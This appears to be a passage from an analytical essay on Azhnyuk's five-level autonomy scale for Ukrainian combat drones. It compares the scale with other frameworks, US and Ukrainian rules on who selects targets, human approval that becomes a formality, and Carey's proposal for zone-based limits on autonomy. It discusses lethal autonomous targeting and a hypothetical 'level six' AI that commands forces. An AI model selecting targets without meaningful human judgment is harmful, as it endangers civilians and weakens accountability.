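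Azhnyuk distinguishes a prototype, a product ready to be made in the millions, and a product already made in the millions. He says his company has found a wide gap between them at each level. Rare failures help explain the gap. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in a ten-flight demonstration, but would occur about 700 times across 7 million flights a year. A successful demonstration therefore gives little idea of how close a system is to mass use. Even if Azhnyuk's 2025 forecast of "singular demos" had come true, most of the work would have remained.

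More data should shorten the tail of rare cases. craigssmith reports in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the Ukrainian defence ministry's dataset for training military AI contains more than two million hours of drone footage. But common scenes will dominate even a dataset that large, and Russian forces keep creating new situations. Humenchuk says that once Ukrainian drones could recognise military vehicles, Russian troops began switching to civilian cars.

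Azhnyuk says progress could be much faster than it was with cars because AI coding tools are improving so quickly. The same trend led him to cut his estimate for useful humanoid robots on the battlefield from ten years to about five. Coding tools can shorten the software work at every level, but they help less with the supply of cameras or the time it takes to see how a drone behaves through a winter at the front.

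### Cost, recognition and camouflage

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous weapons, expects it to take 10 to 15 years before armies rely fully on autonomous drones. In a 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she named cost and the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians among the obstacles. Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, expects autonomy to handle "certain standardized missions" in five to ten years. Full reliance would come later, so the two estimates are closer than they seem.

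Azhnyuk says full autonomy need not be expensive, since the parts in his company's systems cost only hundreds of dollars. But that is a lot to add to a one-way Lupynis, which costs about $480. At Gromov's hit rate, higher levels could improve the drone's hit rate by at most another 1.4-fold, so autonomy that added more than about $190 would raise the cost of each hit even if every flight succeeded. Spending more makes sense if the drone can be reused, if it can reach targets that a pilot cannot, or if the army values the pilot's time highly enough.

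Azhnyuk answers concerns about civilians by saying that virtually none remain near the Ukrainian front line. He accepts that a counterterrorist operation among civilians would carry a different level of responsibility. His answer works for a strip a few kilometres deep but is weaker for the medium-range drones that hunt Russian supplies 150 kilometres or more behind the front, where military and civilian traffic share the roads. Humenchuk says that as Russian troops begin using civilian cars, developers will have to improve their recognition software while allowing for the risk of hitting civilians by mistake.

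When a podcast host asked what would happen if fog rolled in and the drones attacked the wrong thing, Azhnyuk replied that a mortar can miss by half a kilometre. Within five to ten years, he said, it would be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they would be more likely to cause unintended damage. But greater precision doesn't help if the software has picked the wrong vehicle. His prediction depends on how often that happens, and he didn't give a figure. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia doesn't help estimate the rate, because Yildirim reported that it crashed before reaching its target.

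Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, pointed to the limits of sensors in the same IEEE Spectrum article. Software can't recognise what the camera doesn't show, and a cheap drone has to use a cheap camera. Azhnyuk's companies merged in December 2026 partly so that they could tune their cameras to what the autonomy software needs. Supply is also a problem. The EU's entire annual output of thermal cameras would cover only three to four months of Ukrainian demand, at four times the cost, according to Luke Smith's report of the March event. A project that Azhnyuk's companies launched in October aims to quadruple Europe's output of thermal sensors and double that of the United States within three years. Even if it succeeds, the extra sensors won't speed the climb before about 2029.

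Marc Lange, a defence analyst, pointed to camouflage. The Fourth Law says TFL-1 can track camouflaged targets, but only after a pilot has found and marked them. At level 3 the software would have to detect a vehicle under a net on its own. Even good tracking results from level 1 can't show that it would detect one.

### "Level six"

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who co-hosted the podcast episode, proposed a "level six", in which a single AI would take in all the battlefield data, choose the targets and command the whole force. The transcript attributes this line to his co-host, Brandon Anderson, but the same speaker later says he wrote an article about drones in 2013. Smith discusses that article in *The future of war is the future of society*, a post on his blog, Noahpinion.

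Asked how soon this could happen, Azhnyuk said that "technically, it could be done now", with some engineering work still to do. He saw deployment as harder, because an army makes decisions at every level from the platoon upwards and an AI might make all of them or only some. He gave the recent American and Israeli operations in Iran as the nearest existing example. According to public claims, software from the American company Palantir helped to designate targets there. He described such a system as one that searches the data and proposes a long list of targets, which a person then approves by pressing OK. Someone who approves a thousand targets at once may not examine any of them closely.

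Azhnyuk gave no date for level six. He said the most important question was whether "us or our adversaries" would get there first, since a side that made decisions a thousand times faster would force the other to catch up. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

Azhnyuk acknowledged that such a system could make wrong decisions, and that it would probably direct soldiers as well as drones. When Smith said it would then have to choose to sacrifice lives on its own side, Azhnyuk replied, "Of course." He thinks safety research is very important, but says it should not slow development, because a country's survival may depend on having these systems.

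## Who uses the scale, and what can be said against it

Azhnyuk told the Latent Space podcast that his five levels "sort of got picked up by the industry". Little published evidence supports this. Ukrainian soldiers, officials and rival companies mostly describe drones by what they do, and The Fourth Law seems to be the only maker that has publicly rated its products on the scale. Critics seem to have ignored the scale, but several arguments about autonomy scales and autonomous weapons in general apply to it.

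### The search for users

Outside The Fourth Law's own announcements, the clearest use of the list is in Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which presents the five levels as the company's "public roadmap" rather than as a way to grade drones in general. The trade publications that printed the list in July 2025 were reporting on the company's funding round.

An agreed set of levels, such as Azhnyuk's, could prevent confusion about what a drone can do by itself. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested drones from seven companies against moving ground targets and recommended buying from six of them. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Головне в Україні, 2026) reports that the drones carried modules for automatic terminal guidance, which is level 1. But its headline says that AI drones find and destroy targets by themselves, which would be level 3.

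People closer to the work also describe autonomy by task rather than by numbered level. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls what exists now "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. The Kyiv Independent writes about "last-mile targeting".

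Engineers may still use Azhnyuk's levels in meetings or in talks with investors. Only his company's products have visibly spread, and a manufacturer can install TFL-1 without accepting the ranking behind its name. The Fourth Law numbers its products after the levels, so a customer who learns the scale also learns what the company plans to sell next. Rivals therefore have a reason to avoid the scale, since advertising a "level 1" drone would mean using The Fourth Law's numbering.

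The sales plan also helps explain the scale's odd second level, automated bombing, which barely changes the human's role but is a separate product. The company's anti-Shahed module fits none of the levels and has a name instead of a level number. In *AI’s real market lies in making it lethal, not safe*, a newspaper column about the podcast, Brown (2026) remarked that Azhnyuk "has a product to sell", but thought his description of full autonomy was "probably not far from the truth".

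Mentions of "five levels" elsewhere don't show Azhnyuk's influence, because several older scales also have five. Drone Industry Insights published one for civilian drones in 2019. The firm's infographic, *The 5 Drone Autonomy Levels*, covers human involvement, the drone's activity and obstacle avoidance. Exyn, an American maker of drones that map mines, has its own scale. In *Beyond Pixie Dust*, Deptula and colleagues (2022) proposed another five levels to the US Air Force to help its pilots and engineers understand each other. As Drone Industry Insights pointed out, no single authority defines the terms used for drone autonomy, so two companies can both correctly call very different products autonomous.

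### Level 4 without level 3

A drone can perform the task of one level without being able to do everything below it, although a numbered scale suggests otherwise. The early version of Russia's Shahed attack drone flew itself hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that planners had entered before launch, but it could not detect a target. It therefore performed the task of level 4, as Azhnyuk loosely described it on the podcast, without those of levels 1 to 3. (The company's written roadmap requires navigation without GPS, and the early Shahed relied heavily on satellite signals.) It would be misleading to call the drone level 4, which implies that it chose its own targets, or level 0, which implies that it needed a pilot.

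The problem affects more than one drone. If software either performs or doesn't perform each of five tasks, there are 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. A cumulative scale can describe only six of them: no tasks, the first task, the first two, and so on up to all five. Many of the other 26 would make little sense in practice, but others match real drones, including the early Shahed and the Ukrainian long-range drones that navigate by camera to a target chosen in advance. The Bumblebee and Pasika don't fit any of the 32 combinations, because they automate only parts of some tasks.

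In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military abandon levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board argued that levels draw attention to the machine when designers should be thinking about how people and machines work together. It also pointed out that a system performs several functions at once, with different amounts of human control over each, and that the division of work changes during a mission. It considered the effort spent reconciling rival definitions a waste of time and money.

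The board wanted designers to state which functions the human performs and which the computer performs, in each phase of the mission and at each level of command. For a drone with TFL-1, the designer would state that a reconnaissance crew finds the target, a pilot flies the drone there and locks on, and the software steers the last 500 metres. This description is longer than "level 1", but a commander can see from it which parts of the mission still depend on the radio link.

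Azhnyuk's scale is less open to this criticism than some older ones. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best known of these in 1978. Its ten steps range from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. They describe how much the computer decides, but not what it decides about. Azhnyuk's levels name the tasks, so an engineer who treated them as a checklist and ignored their order would have much of what the board asked for.

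Another approach, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), began as a US government project and rates a system on the complexity of its environment, the complexity of its mission, and its independence from humans. It could therefore separate easy and hard versions of the same task, which Azhnyuk's levels don't. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of several tests into an autonomy level, rather than a test itself.

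But combining the axes into one number loses information again. With equal weights, a drone that scores 8 for environment, 2 for mission and 5 for independence gets the same average as one that scores 2, 8 and 5. Azhnyuk's eight dimensions avoid this because he never adds them up. They are still only a partial answer because he gives no method for scoring them and the first dimension is the same five-step scale.

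In *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025), Vitaliy Goncharuk makes the opposite complaint, that the word "autonomy" already covers too much. Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI Committee from 2019 to 2023, would call a weapon autonomous only if it can carry out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data, including GPS. Neither the early Shahed nor any drone limited to levels 1 to 4 meets that definition. He argues that armies that accept looser definitions will keep buying small upgrades that fail once the enemy jams the signals.

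Goncharuk's definition makes exaggeration harder, but it also discards useful distinctions. It would exclude terminal guidance, the form of autonomy with the most evidence of success in combat. Goncharuk also has a product to sell. He runs A19Lab, which develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, and he specialises in navigation.

### Who selects the target

The most important legal distinction falls at level 3. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, however skillfully it steers itself to them.

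| Drone | Azhnyuk's scale | Who or what selects the target | Autonomous weapon under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with TFL-1 | Level 1 | The pilot | No |
| Bomber with TFL-2 | Level 2 | The operator | No |
| Quadcopters in the test near Bakhmut | Level 3 | The software | Yes |
| Early Shahed | Level 4 task, without level 3 | Planners, before launch | No |

A higher level on Azhnyuk's scale doesn't always mean that a weapon needs more legal scrutiny. Because the levels are numbered in equal steps, the move from level 2 to level 3 looks no more serious than the move from level 1 to level 2, though only the move to level 3 takes the choice of target away from a person. Level 3 also covers both detecting a target and deciding to attack it, but the legal distinction is between those two functions.

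The directive permits weapons beyond that line and doesn't require a human in the loop. But commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Ukraine's rules are stricter on paper. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. Yet Ukraine then had no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and no binding international agreement specifically covered them.

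If the ministry enforces its rules, Ukrainian units can't use level 3 as Azhnyuk defines it. The Fourth Law doesn't object to regulation in principle. When Ukraine's Arms Monitor asked whether international agreements would limit Ukrainian AI, the company called such agreements "a competitive advantage, not a constraint" because they build trust with partners.

Human approval can also be a formality. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to a machine that is faster and seems more authoritative. An operator who approves every object the software outlines is officially choosing the targets, but the result is close to level 3. To find out whether operators are exercising their own judgment, an army would need to know how often they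 reject the software's suggestions and whether they are right to.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that the pressures of battle will push aside human judgments about proportionate force and the risk to civilians. Small Wars Journal adds that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an unlawful attack. Azhnyuk's returning bomber and a one-way drone could both be at level 3, but the bomber would bring back a recording, while the one-way drone would destroy any recording it carried.

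### Artillery and the choice of target

Azhnyuk answers such concerns by comparing autonomous drones to artillery, where the human decision also comes before the shot. He has a point about timing, since armies have long used weapons that they cannot call back after launch, and the law does not require a person to approve the last 500 metres of a shell's flight.

A mortar and an autonomous drone go wrong in different ways, because only the drone picks its own target. If a mortar shell can land half a kilometre from its aim point, which is Azhnyuk's figure, the crew has to consider who is inside a circle of about 0.8 square kilometres. A drone that searches an area five kilometres by five could attack anywhere in 25 square kilometres, about 30 times as much. It may also arrive half an hour after launch, by which time people may have moved.

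In the drone's favour, it won't attack an empty field or a house unless its software mistakes one for a target. The danger depends on how many harmless things in the area look like targets. Suppose the software recognises every army lorry but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for one. On a road with one army lorry and a hundred civilian vehicles, it would identify two targets on average, one of them civilian. In an area with no civilian vehicles, the same software would never make that mistake. An error rate measured at a front line with no civilian traffic is therefore a poor guide to how safe the drone would be on a busy road.

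A homing torpedo is a closer comparison than a shell because it can also search for a target after launch. But it usually operates where there are far fewer objects to confuse with one another than on a road.

Azhnyuk also predicts that using weapons without AI will become immoral, and he expects the same of driving a car by hand on public roads. This is plausible for weapons that miss often, but it doesn't justify level 3. A drone with terminal guidance already uses AI to hit more accurately, and a person still chooses its target. To show that people should stop choosing targets, Azhnyuk would need evidence that software chooses them better than pilots do in the places where the army plans to use it.

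He also argues from necessity. He told the podcast that someone who meets a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards. Ukraine's emergency is a strong reason to accept some risk from new weapons, but a weaker reason to accept the same risk everywhere, because a mistake in a town would do far more harm than one at an empty front line.

### Limits that change with the map

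Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, has proposed a way to take those differences into account. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, he agrees with Azhnyuk that the important human decisions can come before launch. Approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator who isn't overloaded, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He says an operator who approves targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

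Carey goes too far in calling the human in the loop "effectively dead". He acknowledges that the enemy can't jam the link to fibre-optic drones, which Ukraine's National Guard now mostly uses. His points about time and attention still apply to these drones, especially if one person has to supervise many of them.

His proposal has two parts. First, commanders would choose a drone's program, meaning the kinds of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may decide alone. Commanders of US warships with the Aegis air-defence system already do something similar when they select rules for different threats and do not approve every interception. But a drone may cross a village, a friendly position and empty enemy ground in a single flight, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing its program on the way.

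Commanders would therefore also divide the battlefield into zones. Each zone would have a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time, and each type of drone would need a certificate showing what it can do reliably. In a zone without civilians or friendly troops, a certified drone could attack a defined class of target by itself for a set period. Near a hospital, only a drone with a higher certificate could do so, and others would need direct human control. The map would be loaded before launch, so the drone's limits would change at zone boundaries without a radio link. If the time ran out, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

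Armies already map zones where they permit or forbid fire, and Carey would have those maps also show how much autonomy drones may have in each zone. The maps would record who classified each zone and when. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether that person had classified the zone correctly and whether the drone should have been certified.

Carey's safeguard would change the order of Azhnyuk's scale by requiring a level 4 ability before anyone let a drone use level 3. A drone can follow the limits on a map only if it can determine its position, even under jamming, and navigating without GPS is level 4. Even good navigation drifts, so a drone that might be 500 metres from its estimated position would have to stay at least that far from the edge of a zone it must not attack in.

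The eight dimensions don't fill this gap, because Azhnyuk didn't mention civilians or friendly troops when he described the "environment" dimension. He could easily add them.

It is harder to keep the map accurate as the battle moves, and Carey admits that classifying zones correctly is "the real work". His method suits the nearly empty belt along the front better than the supply roads far behind it, where a zone may never be free of civilians. Certification would also need tests that don't yet seem to be routine. The defence ministry's September trial was about guiding drones to moving targets, so success wouldn't show that a drone can tell an army driver from a civilian one.

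Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, worries about a loss of human control that a scale of autonomy cannot prevent. 24 Канал reported that in a September 2026 interview with the Telegraph, he called autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium" and warned that "humanity is losing control". *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* (Amir, 2026) reports that he also described AI as a "digital panopticon". His warning carries weight because his own forces depend on drones. For now, 24 Канал noted, people still make the decisions and control the drones.

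Brovdi worries about the race between countries. He said that two opposing camps could not agree to slow AI development, and that nobody could predict the consequences. Azhnyuk sees the same race and concludes that Ukraine must not slow down. His company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave an interview in October that LB.ua headlined "It is already impossible to stop the development". Carey's zones could restrain only an army that wants to limit its own drones, so they would not restrain an unwilling enemy.
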